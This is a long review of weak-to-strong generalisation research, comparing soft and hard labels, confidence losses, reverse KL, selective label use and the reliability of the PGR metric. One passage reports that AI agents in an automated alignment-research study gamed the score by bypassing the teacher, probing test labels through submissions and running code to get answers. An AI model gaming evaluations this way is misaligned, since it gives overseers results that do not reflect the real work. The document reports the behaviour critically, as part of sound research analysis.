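Vision researchers have compared soft and hard labels directly, but mainly in semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a small set of correctly labelled examples and a larger set that it or a related model has labelled. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) finds that hard labels are most common in that field, partly because they push the boundary between classes away from the examples. It also notes that soft labels give weaker gradients, which can be a problem for larger networks, but some of the studies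 it covers report better results with soft labels.

*Humble Teachers Teach Better Students for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2021) has one of the more controlled comparisons of hard and soft labels. The model was trained to find and name objects in photographs, with correct labels for 10% of the training images. Its mean average precision, which reflects both finding objects and avoiding false detections, was 30.97 with soft labels and 27.97 with hard labels. According to the paper, this contradicts earlier findings on image classification.

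Its teacher, however, was a running average of the student's own weights, not a separate weaker model. The researchers made the hard labels by keeping only predictions above a confidence threshold, which determined how many objects the student learned from. The three-point difference therefore reflects the selection of predictions as well as their format. The student also had access to correct labels throughout, which gave it another way to overcome its teacher's errors.

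Correct labels are an even bigger problem for interpreting *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, which uses a weak teacher to shorten the training of a stronger model. The student minimises its ordinary loss on the true labels plus a temporary distillation term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{true labels}}+\gamma\,\lambda(u)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} .$$

The weight $\lambda(u)$ rises, stays level and then falls during training, where $u$ is the stage of training and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. For classification, the second loss is the KL divergence from the teacher's softened probabilities, with a temperature that drops from 6 to 1. The weight drops to zero permanently once the student has matched or outperformed the teacher in two consecutive checks.

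A weak teacher's soft labels affected how fast the student learned far more than its best accuracy. In the most favourable ImageNet result, a ResNet-50 taught by a ResNet-18 with 70.73% accuracy reached 65% accuracy 4.75 times sooner than it did without the teacher, but its best accuracy was 77.11% in both cases. Across all the image-classification experiments, the teacher changed the student's best accuracy by between −0.57 and +0.61 points.

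The student without a teacher is the equivalent of the strong ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment. It trained on true labels and beat the ResNet-18 by more than 6 points. A student that receives the same true labels plus temporary guidance will therefore have a PGR close to 100%, almost regardless of what the teacher contributes. Replacing the soft labels with hard ones in this design could show which type speeds up training more, but not which type lets a student overcome errors when it has no correct labels.

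Other vision experiments, such as Burns and colleagues' AlexNet experiment, train the student only on the weak teacher's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students trained on a different kind of image from their teachers. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, such as added noise or blur, the student did worse than its weak teacher. The same training procedure could therefore produce a gain or a loss depending on the images.

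### The results side by side

The table lists results from students that had no true labels. Where a study reports several figures, the table gives their range across teachers, students or datasets.

| Task and source | Label type | Classes | PGR | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, Burns and colleagues | Soft | 2 | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | Stopping point chosen with weak labels |
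| Reward modelling, Burns and colleagues | Soft | 2 | About 10% | Student compares two replies |
| Chess, Burns and colleagues | Hard | Dozens of legal moves | Near 0 to above 40% | Five passes; student writes the move |
| AlexNet to DINO, Burns and colleagues | Not specified | 1,000 | 58% and 41.5% | Only a linear classifier is trained |
| CIFAR-100, Furlanello and colleagues | Soft | 100 | 41% and 90% | No pretraining; teacher had trained on the same images |
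| Three classification tasks, Shi and colleagues | Presumably soft | 2 | 38% to 57% | Qwen models |
| Written maths solutions, Shi and colleagues | Hard, per token | Whole vocabulary | 7% to 66% | Teacher trained to follow instructions, student not |
| Slot filling, Cui and colleagues | Hard, per token | Whole vocabulary | −14.5% | Five teachers; Bayesian loss |
| Slot filling, Cui and colleagues | Token with a probability | Whole vocabulary | 45.3% | As above |
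| Slot filling, Cui and colleagues | Soft, partly from the student | Whole vocabulary | 66.8% | As above |

Students have outperformed their teachers when trained on either hard or soft labels. The evidence for soft labels is broader and includes a replication by the research group EleutherAI, which found a positive PGR on 21 language datasets with smaller open models. In the table, the gains with hard labels come from chess and written maths solutions.

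The table can't show which label type produces the larger gain. Except in the slot-filling rows, the soft-label and hard-label results come from different tasks, and usually from different models and numbers of classes. The ranges for soft and hard labels also overlap.

PGR is hard to compare across studies even when the student and dataset are the same. Cui and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both trained Qwen-7B on the science questions. With TinyLlama as the teacher and no extra loss term, Cui and colleagues' student beat its teacher by 10.1 points, for a PGR of 60.3%. Shi and colleagues' student beat a much better teacher by only 3.5 points, yet its PGR was 56.5%, less than 4 percentage points lower. PGR differences of that size between a soft-label study and a hard-label study could easily come from the choice of teacher.

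## Training methods that loosen the student's imitation of the teacher

Plain training trains the student to imitate all of the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues reduced this imitation with a confidence loss, which replaces part of the teacher's label with the student's own current answer.

For a two-class task, let $q$ be the teacher's probability of "yes", $p$ the student's, and $\hat p$ the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

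$$L=(1-\alpha)\,H(q,p)+\alpha\,H(\hat p,p)=H\big((1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,\hat p,\;p\big),$$

so the student trains towards a single target that mixes the two models' answers. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.2 while the student gives it 0.8. Plain training pushes the student towards the teacher's mistake, with a gradient of 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the gradient is zero. Even if the teacher gave "yes" a probability of 0, the target would be 0.75 and the student would keep its answer. Ji and Zhu's formula for mixing true labels into distillation works in the same way, but it uses correct hard labels. The hard label here is the student's own guess, so training preserves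 the student's mistakes as well as its corrections.

Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples count as "yes", rather than fixing it at 0.5. In a batch of four where the student's probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, only the first two count as "yes". If the teacher gives the third example a probability of 0.6, its target is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the loss pushes the student towards "no" although both models gave "yes" a probability above 0.5.

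This rule keeps the student from reinforcing the same answer for every example, but it also gives the student information about how common each class is. That information was accurate because Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets. For other class proportions, they say the threshold should be based on the weak model's predictions. They consider the rule practical only for tasks with few classes.

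### Where the gain from the confidence loss comes from

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain training. On some datasets the loss helped little or reduced performance, for instance when teacher and student were close in size.

The class prior probably explains only a small part of this. Burns and colleagues report that the balancing rule had little or no effect for most pairs of models and most datasets, although it made a significant difference in a few.

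The confidence loss makes the teacher's signal harder to separate from the student's self-training. For the largest students, $\alpha$, the weight on the student's own answer, passes 0.5 after about 13% of training. The student's answer then outweighs the teacher's on every example, so the teacher's labels have most of their influence early. Under plain training, students often did best partway through and then learned the teacher's errors. The confidence loss seems to preserve much of that earlier state. When the gap between the models was large, using true labels to pick the best stopping point added 15 percentage points to PGR under plain training, but only about 5 under the confidence loss. The confidence loss also reduced the student's agreement with the teacher, mainly on examples the teacher got wrong.

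Self-training can only help if the student's early answers are better than the teacher's. In Burns and colleagues' test with the teacher's answer written into every prompt, the student copied the teacher from the start, so there was little else for the confidence loss to reinforce. Average PGR under that loss was 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks.

None of this depends much on soft labels. If the teacher's label in the earlier example were a hard "no", the target would be 0.75 instead of 0.8. The confidence loss might therefore work nearly as well with hard labels, but all the language-task results come from training with soft labels.

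Burns and colleagues also tried more general ways of limiting imitation, including stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA and a loss designed for noisy labels, but none brought a significant improvement. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at reproducing those labels, especially early in training, but did not improve their final accuracy. The students disagreed with the teacher more, but evidently not often enough on the examples it had got wrong. These results count against regularisation as the main source of the gain, although the researchers did not fully tune every method and the soft labels may already have regularised the students.

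### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to teach Llama 3 8B from soft labels. The team calculated PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the examples, so a student can't improve it just by changing the probability threshold above which it answers "yes", although that could raise its accuracy.

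On four of the 25 datasets, all the models scored above 0.999, so there was almost no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21. However, EleutherAI's default loss included the confidence term, with $\alpha = 0.5$, so these results are not strictly a replication of plain training.

In EleutherAI's direct comparison, the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI's own tests, which also take into account the size of each difference, gave p values of .135 (paired t-test) and .079 (Wilcoxon signed-rank test). The confidence loss must therefore have done worse on some of the other five datasets by a margin that was large compared with its typical win. EleutherAI estimates that its models fall in a size range where Burns and colleagues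 also saw little effect, so the result doesn't contradict the much larger gain with GPT-4.

If a student is more accurate than its teacher, its answers should make better training labels. EleutherAI tested this by having the student relabel its training data, training a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeating the process. Performance did not consistently improve, possibly because a copy of the same model can easily learn the errors that remain in the student's labels.

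Another EleutherAI experiment comes close to testing error averaging alone. The researchers used activations from a middle layer of the pretrained student to find each test example's 50 nearest neighbours, then predicted its label from the teacher's labels on those neighbours. This averages the teacher's errors over inputs that the pretrained model represents similarly, without fine-tuning. It did poorly on many datasets compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although it occasionally beat the fine-tuned student. Averaging over neighbours in these features was therefore not enough to explain the usual gain. Averaging could still contribute in a fine-tuned student, because fine-tuning may produce a representation in which neighbours share a class more often.

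EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks.

### Reverse KL divergence

Unlike the confidence loss, which changes the target, reversing the KL divergence changes how the loss penalises a student for missing it. Training on soft labels minimises the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which weights each class by the teacher's probability. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, weights each class by the student's.

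Suppose the teacher gives fox, dog and cat probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The two losses differ when the student can't match those probabilities exactly, as in the two sets of student probabilities below.

| Student's probabilities (fox, dog, cat) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability over everything the teacher rates as plausible, even though that student gives "cat" far too much probability. Reverse KL is lower for the student that concentrates its probability on "fox" and gives almost none to the teacher's second choice.

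Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that reverse KL suits a weak teacher. They say that a strong teacher's smaller probabilities carry useful information about class similarity, but a weak teacher's are often noise, so the student should concentrate on the classes the teacher is confident about. They also proved the misfit inequality for reverse KL, independently of Mulgund and Pabbaraju but under the same assumptions.

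Their experiments did not test the argument about noisy minor classes, because every task had two classes. The student had to choose the more harmless or more helpful of two replies. With two classes, reverse KL can help for a different reason. If $z_p$ and $z_q$ are the log-odds of the student's and teacher's probabilities, the gradients with respect to the student's log-odds are

$$\text{forward: } p-q,\qquad \text{reverse: } p(1-p)(z_p-z_q).$$

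When a student gives an answer probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the gradients of forward and reverse KL with respect to the student's logit are almost equal, at 0.20 and 0.21. If the student's probability is 0.99 instead, the forward KL gradient is 0.69 and the reverse KL gradient is only 0.05. Like the confidence loss, reverse KL lets a confident student keep its answer, which helps only if the student is right.

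Yao and colleagues also tested reverse cross-entropy, $H(p,q)$. For a single two-class example, this loss is linear in the student's prediction $p$, so it is lowest when the student is certain of the teacher's preferred class. The optimum is therefore the same as with a hard label, but the size of the gradient depends on the teacher's confidence.

With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and dataset, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of them. The gains were small with larger Qwen2.5 models, as these accuracies (in percent) show.

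| Teacher and student | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 7B | 95.00 | 95.07 | 95.28 | 95.36 |
| 3B to 14B | 95.90 | 95.70 | 95.80 | 96.10 |
| 7B to 14B | 96.12 | 96.44 | 96.51 | 96.82 |

Cross-entropy and forward KL should train the student in the same way, so the differences between their scores, up to 0.32 points, roughly indicate the noise. Reverse KL's advantage over forward KL is at most 0.22 points, which is smaller than the largest of those differences. Reverse cross-entropy did best in all three rows, which suggests that a student doesn't need to match the teacher's exact probabilities, although the method still used those probabilities to weight each example.

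The reverse losses made a bigger difference when Yao and colleagues corrupted the labels by swapping the teacher's probabilities for the two replies on 30% of the training examples. The GPT-2-Medium student taught by GPT-2-Base then scored 81.7% with forward KL and 90.0% with reverse KL. The advantage was under 1.5 points for the other two pairs of models, and each result comes from a single run. With half of the labels swapped, reverse KL did worse than forward KL for two of the three pairs.

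### Using only some of the teacher's labels

A student can also avoid copying a mistake by not training on it. Burns and colleagues tried training the student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the teacher was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. More recent methods train a separate classifier to decide which labels to use, which requires true labels.

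In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. They made the training labels by checking the student's answers to science questions from the ARC dataset against the true answers. On the target task, the student trains on its own answer if its estimated probability of knowing is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's soft label, mixed with a small contribution from the labels of similar questions. The method therefore combines self-training with deliberate error averaging.

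They compared it with the earlier methods, using Qwen-14B as the student. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Teacher and task | Teacher | Plain | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
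| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

Reverse KL improved results slightly in every row. The confidence loss gained more than four points on SciQ with the GPT-2 teacher, but on BoolQ it left the student below its teacher. The selective method did best throughout, but only it had access to true labels.

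Lang, Huang and Li ran controls that help separate these contributions. The table gives PGR in percent with Qwen-1.8B as the teacher.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Smoothing over similar questions, no true labels | 63.1 | 30.6 | 21.1 |
| Learning from ARC what it knows, but keeping all teacher labels | 64.4 | 33.1 | 29.7 |
| Selection without smoothing | 67.0 | 38.1 | 37.7 |
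| Full method | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

On SciQ, the extra training on ARC produced about three-quarters of the full method's improvement, even though the student still used all the teacher's labels. Both datasets contain science questions, so this training may have helped with the task itself. On CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension and common sense, the same training produced only about a third of the improvement, and choosing between the labels mattered more. Small differences in accuracy look large in the SciQ figures because the gap between teacher and ceiling is under ten points.

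A classifier that predicts which questions a student model knows the answers to may not work on very different questions. A classifier built from ARC data alone could still tell known from unknown SciQ questions, with a ROC AUC of 0.89. On school-level maths problems, its AUC was 0.48, about the same as guessing.

*Trust Functions* assesses the teacher's answers rather than the student's knowledge. A small network estimates whether each answer is correct from the teacher's internal activations at the end of the answer, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers. For general knowledge, the network learned from true labels on one benchmark, MMLU, and was then applied to five others. For competition maths it learned from labels on an easier benchmark, MATH, and for chess it learned from labelled Lichess puzzles in the same collection as the target puzzles. The method transferred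 well between benchmarks with the same format but poorly between formats, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

In chess, a Qwen3-0.6B teacher solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, but a 14-billion-parameter student reached 38.1% when trained on a random selection of the teacher's moves and 44.1% when trained on the trusted ones. Training on the same number of random puzzles with true labels gave 39.9%.

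Most of the student's advantage over true-label training on random puzzles came from the choice of puzzles, not from the teacher's moves being better than the correct ones. About 95% of the trusted moves matched the true labels, and replacing the rest with the true labels lowered the score only slightly, to 43.6%. The trusted puzzles were easier on average, but a random selection of equal difficulty did not help the largest students. A filter that removes wrong labels can also select puzzles that would improve training even if every label were correct.

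### What a high PGR can hide

*Trust Functions* reports "recovery", the share of the gap between the untrained student and the student trained on true labels that a method closes. Recovery can differ greatly from PGR, as the general-knowledge results for a 14-billion-parameter student show. The teacher scored 52.6%. The last column applies the usual PGR formula to the same accuracies.

| Student's training | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
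|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0% | 78% |
| Random selection of teacher's labels | 86.0% | 87% | 97% |
| Trusted labels | 87.1% | 101% | 100% |
| True labels | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |

Because PGR leaves out the student's score before training, the student here has a PGR of 78% before the teacher has contributed anything.

In an April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents raised PGR to 0.97, from the 0.23 that human researchers had reached. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the teacher was Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student Qwen 3-4B-Base, and that the agents' 800 cumulative hours of work cost about $18,000. PGR varied this much with the training method while the two models stayed the same, so a low PGR under plain training doesn't show that the student lacks the knowledge or that the teacher's labels contain too little information.

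The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method's PGR on new tasks was 0.94 for checking maths but only 0.47 for reviewing code. The method produced no significant gain on Anthropic's production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic suspects this may be related to how that model expresses preferences, and the team tried only one simple evaluation method. But Anthropic also acknowledges that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they were given.

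Some agents found ways to raise the score without learning from a weak teacher. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and bypassed the teacher. Another worked out test labels by submitting different answers and seeing how the scores changed. On the code task, an agent ran the programs to find the right answers. The Decoder does not attribute the 0.97 score to these shortcuts. But PGR depends only on three final scores, so a student given leaked correct answers could have the same PGR as one that corrected its teacher's mistakes.

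## Experiments that separate the explanations

To find out why a student beat its teacher, researchers can have one weak teacher label a set of inputs, then separately vary the student and the format of the labels. Most parts of this experiment have precedents.

### Six versions of the same labels

Researchers would train students on the teacher's soft labels, its most probable class, or labels sampled from its predictions. Three other sets of labels would serve as controls: the most probable class weighted by the teacher's confidence, soft labels with all but the largest probability shuffled, and the most probable class smoothed by the same amount for every input. Furlanello and colleagues tested confidence weighting and shuffling only with teachers that were nearly always right on their training data, so a weak teacher could give different results.

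The smoothed labels should have the same average entropy as the soft ones. Suppose a two-class teacher gives its preferred class a probability of 0.95 on half of the inputs and 0.6 on the other half. Smoothed labels with the same average entropy give that class a probability of about 0.84 on every input. If the entropy were matched on each input separately, the smoothed and soft labels would be identical, leaving nothing to compare, because with two classes the preferred class and the entropy together determine the teacher's probabilities.

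Ojha and colleagues used another method, which makes soft labels using noise with a variance of 0.2 and a softmax temperature of 0.15. This method would also work on a weak teacher's top class, with the temperature adjusted until the average entropy matched.

Sampled labels are less accurate than the teacher's top class. If a calibrated two-class teacher always assigns its top class a probability of 0.7, that class is right 70% of the time, but a sampled label is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A student may therefore do worse with sampled labels because they are noisier, and this disadvantage should shrink as the number of inputs grows. Researchers also have to decide whether to draw a new label on each pass through the data or keep the first one. Keeping the first is closer to how a person records a verdict once.

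Confidence weights need rescaling to average 1. Otherwise they reduce the total loss, which can make the student learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to confidence.

Each of these comparisons leaves other explanations open. If soft labels beat uniformly smoothed ones, uniform softness can't fully explain the gain, but softness that varies between inputs might. Shuffling the teacher's confidence values among the inputs would test this, because it keeps the spread of values but removes the information about which inputs the teacher was confident on. Confidence weighting may help only because easier inputs are better to train on. Permuting the probabilities of the classes below the teacher's top choice may harm the student by introducing false similarities between classes. With two classes there is only one such probability, so some of the tasks must have at least three.

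### Three students and the baselines

The main student is the strong pretrained model. The same-size student is used to measure how much a fresh training run can gain without a more capable model. Retraining on a model's own predictions can produce some gain because it can act as regularisation. Wu and Sahai cite an analysis by Mobahi and colleagues in which this retraining gives more weight to the patterns that already dominate the data.

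A badly regularised teacher would inflate this gain, because a student can make up for its teacher's lack of regularisation, as Moniri and Hassani proved. Researchers should therefore tune the teacher before using it to label data.

The same-size student starts from the same parameters as the teacher, so researchers could also test a model of similar ability from a separate pretraining run. However, that model may have learned different things in pretraining.

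The remaining student has the strong model's architecture and random starting weights. On language tasks with a few thousand labels, it might barely beat guessing even if every label were correct. Researchers would then learn nothing about the weak labels from its failure with them. They need to train it on true labels as well, and to include tasks that it can learn from scratch, such as image classification. Partly pretrained versions of the strong model would show whether the gain rises gradually with pretraining.

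Zero-shot and few-shot scores measure how much of the task the strong model can do before fine-tuning. A high zero-shot score means most of the student's accuracy didn't come from the teacher. A low score is harder to interpret, because the prompt may fail to elicit an ability the model has. Few-shot prompts should use the teacher's labels, with true labels in a separate run for comparison.

Dong and colleagues suggest another baseline, the strong model fine-tuned on the true labels that the teacher learned from. Their outperforming ratio divides this model's excess error by that of the weak-to-strong student. If the baseline's excess error is 15% and the student's is 20%, the ratio is 0.75, and training the strong model directly would have been better than using the teacher. The ratio doesn't identify a mechanism, since the strong model could have learned the task from those labels or already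 known it.

Finally, each student should train on several amounts of data, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. Six label types, three students and three dataset sizes make 54 combinations. Running each five times takes 270 training runs per dataset before any tuning, so a sensible start is to train the same-size and strong pretrained students on soft and most-probable-class labels.

### What each explanation predicts

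The table gives the expected accuracy for each label type relative to most-probable-class labels, with the same student and inputs. Elicitation, error averaging and exposure to new inputs share a column because none of them requires probabilities.

| Label | Information in the probabilities | Regularisation | Elicitation, averaging or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Higher | Higher | About the same |
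| Sampled | Higher with enough inputs | Higher if drawn afresh on each pass | Lower with few inputs, about the same with many |
| Confidence-weighted | Somewhat higher | About the same | About the same |
| Permuted | Higher, but less so than soft | As high as soft | About the same |
| Smoothed | About the same | As high as soft | About the same |

The explanations can also combine. If a student can't tell ten inputs apart, it averages their labels, and the teacher's confidence helps only because of this averaging. The benefit therefore depends on both the information in the teacher's confidence and the averaging.

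The next table covers the students and the amount of data. The first three columns cover the gain over the teacher when the labels are the most probable class. The last column covers the extra gain from soft labels, whether it comes from information or regularisation.

| Condition | Elicitation | Error averaging | New inputs | Extra gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-size student | Small | Limited by features it shares with the teacher | Present | Present |
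| Strong pretrained student | Large | Large if its features group inputs by answer | Present | Present |
| Strong student, random start | None | Depends on the features it learns | Present | Present if it can learn the task |
| Prompt with five weak labels | Most of the gain | Very little | Very little | None |
| More weak labels | Levels off early | Grows until mainly shared errors remain | Grows with coverage | May shrink if hard labels catch up |

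### Splitting a ten-point gain

The accuracies in this example are invented. The teacher scores 70%, and its students score as follows.

| | Most probable class | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same-size student | 71% | 73% |
| Strong pretrained student | 77% | 80% |

The strong student with soft labels beats its teacher by 10 points. That gain splits into four parts:

$$80-70=(71-70)+(73-71)+(77-71)+\big[(80-77)-(73-71)\big]=1+2+6+1 .$$

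- 1 point comes from retraining the same model on new inputs.
- 2 points come from giving the same-size student soft labels.
- 6 points come from using the stronger student with hard labels.
- 1 point is an interaction, because soft labels add 3 points for the strong student but only 2 for the same-size one.

The interaction can't be attributed to the labels or the student alone. One could equally credit soft labels with 3 points and the stronger student with 6, or soft labels with 2 and the stronger student with 7. The interaction also isn't evidence of elicitation, because Mandal and colleagues found that the advantage of soft labels depended on network size even in students with no pretraining. Small networks benefited more in their case, which would make the interaction negative.

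The one-point gain from retraining also combines the effect of the new inputs with the effect of retraining itself. To separate them, another student of the same size could train on the teacher's own training inputs, with the teacher's predictions as labels. If it also scored 71%, the new inputs would seem unnecessary. However, the teacher is probably more accurate on inputs it has already trained on, so the two sets of labels would differ in quality.

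Researchers who tested only the strong student with soft labels would have measured the same 10-point gain. They might have attributed all of it to elicitation, although at least 3 of those points appear without a stronger student.

### What the six points contain

The 6 points can't come from the teacher's probabilities. They may still come from a mix of elicitation and better error averaging, because pretraining can provide both the answers and features that group inputs by answer.

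Testing the randomly initialised student can't separate the effect of pretrained knowledge from that of useful features, because removing pretraining takes away both. If the student scored 72% with hard labels, we would know that pretraining adds 5 points for that architecture, but not how much of the gain comes from each.

Researchers could separate them better by controlling where the label errors fall. Suppose 1,000 inputs form 20 clusters of 50 in the strong student's pretrained features, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same correct answer. Researchers could create two sets of labels from the true ones:

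- Scattered errors: they flip 15 of the 50 labels in every cluster.
- Clustered errors: they flip all 50 labels in six clusters and none in the rest.

Both label sets are 70% accurate, but one has scattered errors and the other has clustered errors. In both sets, the errors are placed according to the student's own features, unlike in the equally accurate label sets of Burns and colleagues. A student that could only take the majority label in each cluster would score 100% with scattered errors and 70% with clustered ones. If the strong student scored 85% with clustered errors, it must have corrected at least half of the wrong labels by some other means.

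The strong student might still have learned a rule from the 14 correctly labelled clusters and applied it to the other six. That would be the simpler explanation if a randomly initialised student did equally well. Real clusters also rarely have a single correct answer, and selecting those that do would make the task easier than usual.

Varying the number of weak labels also helps separate the explanations. If the strong student scored 76% with 20 weak labels and 77% with 10,000, averaging over many similar inputs could explain little of its gain. If it needed thousands of labels to get past 71%, averaging or ordinary learning would be more likely explanations. Elicitation would still be possible, because the student may need many examples to identify an unusual task.

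### Correcting the teacher's threshold

A student can look better than it is because its teacher uses the wrong threshold to choose between "yes" and "no". Suppose a test has 500 questions with the answer "yes" and 500 with the answer "no". At a threshold of 0.5, the teacher gets 220 of the "yes" questions and 480 of the "no" questions right, for 70% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.35, it gets 370 and 410 right, for 78%.

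Suppose a teacher scores 70% because it is biased towards "no", and adjusting its decision threshold would raise that to 78%. A student that scores 78% may not have learned anything new about the questions, because it could have gained the 8 points by correcting the same bias. The balancing rule in the confidence loss, for instance, can make that correction.

The size of the problem in weak-to-strong training is unknown, but it can be severe elsewhere. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) tested simple neural networks that predicted disease from two health datasets. The networks ranked patients fairly well, with ROC AUCs of 0.818 and 0.839, but their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was only 0.579 and 0.572, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper estimated that the best possible decisions from the same data would have scored 0.16 and 0.19 higher.

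Researchers can choose the teacher's threshold using some of the true labels from its half of the data, provided the teacher has not trained on them. In the example, adding $\ln(0.65/0.35)\approx 0.62$ to the log-odds of every prediction turns a probability of 0.35 into 0.5. Researchers should derive all the label types from these corrected probabilities and use the corrected teacher as the baseline for the students.

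Reporting both accuracy and ROC AUC helps to detect any remaining threshold effects. If accuracy rises while AUC stays the same, a better threshold is the likely reason. If AUC rises while accuracy stays the same, the student may rank the inputs better but have a poor threshold.

AUC alone isn't enough, because people who use a classifier have to choose a threshold. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) mentions the criticism that AUC treats all thresholds equally, and argues that AUC also has shortcomings as a measure of how well a model generalises.

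### How calibration passes to the student

A student's confidence also depends on its teacher's. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied expected calibration error (ECE), the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For two classes, their theorem implies

$$\left|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}}-\text{ECE}_{\text{teacher}}\right|\le\sqrt{1-e^{-d}} ,$$

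where $d$ is the average KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's. A student that copies its teacher exactly has a $d$ of 0 and therefore inherits the teacher's calibration. The limit loosens quickly as the student departs from the teacher. With $d = 0.01$, the two errors can differ by up to 0.10. If the teacher's ECE is 0.049, the student's could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.15.

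Yao and colleagues tested this on a task of choosing the more harmless of two replies, using Pythia and GPT-2 models and 4,000 weakly labelled examples. Larger models tended to have a higher expected calibration error (ECE). For a given student, ECE fell and then rose as the teacher got larger. Yao and colleagues suggest that a larger teacher may be less well calibrated, while the student's disagreement with it also changes.

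Training the students for more epochs lowered both their accuracy and their ECE towards the teacher's. GPT-2-XL's accuracy eventually fell below its teacher's 90.95%. A researcher who chose the best-calibrated student could therefore end up with the one that had copied the most errors.

These students trained on soft labels, so the experiments don't show how well a student trained on hard labels inherits its teacher's calibration. Such a student may be overconfident even if its teacher is well calibrated, which could distort a comparison of test losses without changing accuracy.

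Average calibration can also hide important errors. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, warn that a strong student model may become confidently wrong on examples in its teacher's blind spots. Researchers should therefore report the student's confidence separately for the teacher's errors it corrects, the teacher's correct answers it gets wrong, and the teacher's answers it copies.

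Some of the copied errors would have occurred anyway, because some questions are hard for both models. The ceiling model's errors give an estimate of how many. If a student repeats 180 of its teacher's 300 errors and the ceiling model makes 70 of the same 300, the weak labels can account for only the excess of about 110.

### Using PGR alongside accuracy

PGR is still a common measure of success, including in Anthropic's 2026 experiments with AI agents, but it is unsuitable as the main outcome here. The same-size student's ceiling is the teacher's pretrained model, trained on true labels for the other half of the data. This ceiling should score about the same as the teacher, so PGR would divide the student's gain by a number close to zero. In the invented example, the same-size student trained on soft labels would have a PGR of 300% if its ceiling were 71%. The strong student would have a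 PGR of 50% if its ceiling were 90%, although it gained more than three times as many points.

Even a moderate gap between teacher and ceiling makes PGR noisier than accuracy. In one text-classification result from Cui and colleagues, where the gap was about 21 points, the student's accuracy was 77.5% ± 0.9 and its PGR was 42.1% ± 4.2. With a 2-point gap, the same variation in accuracy would have changed PGR by about 45 percentage points.

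*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the weak model beats the strong ceiling, and leaves those results blank. This avoids reporting a meaningless number, but dropping such datasets from an average could bias the average. Raw accuracies and AUCs should still be reported for these datasets.

The order of averaging and computing PGR also matters. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied PGR to probes for true answers inside models trained to answer falsely in some contexts. Two of its datasets had similar floor and ceiling scores, which made their PGR values noisy, so the researchers averaged the AUC values across datasets before taking the ratio.

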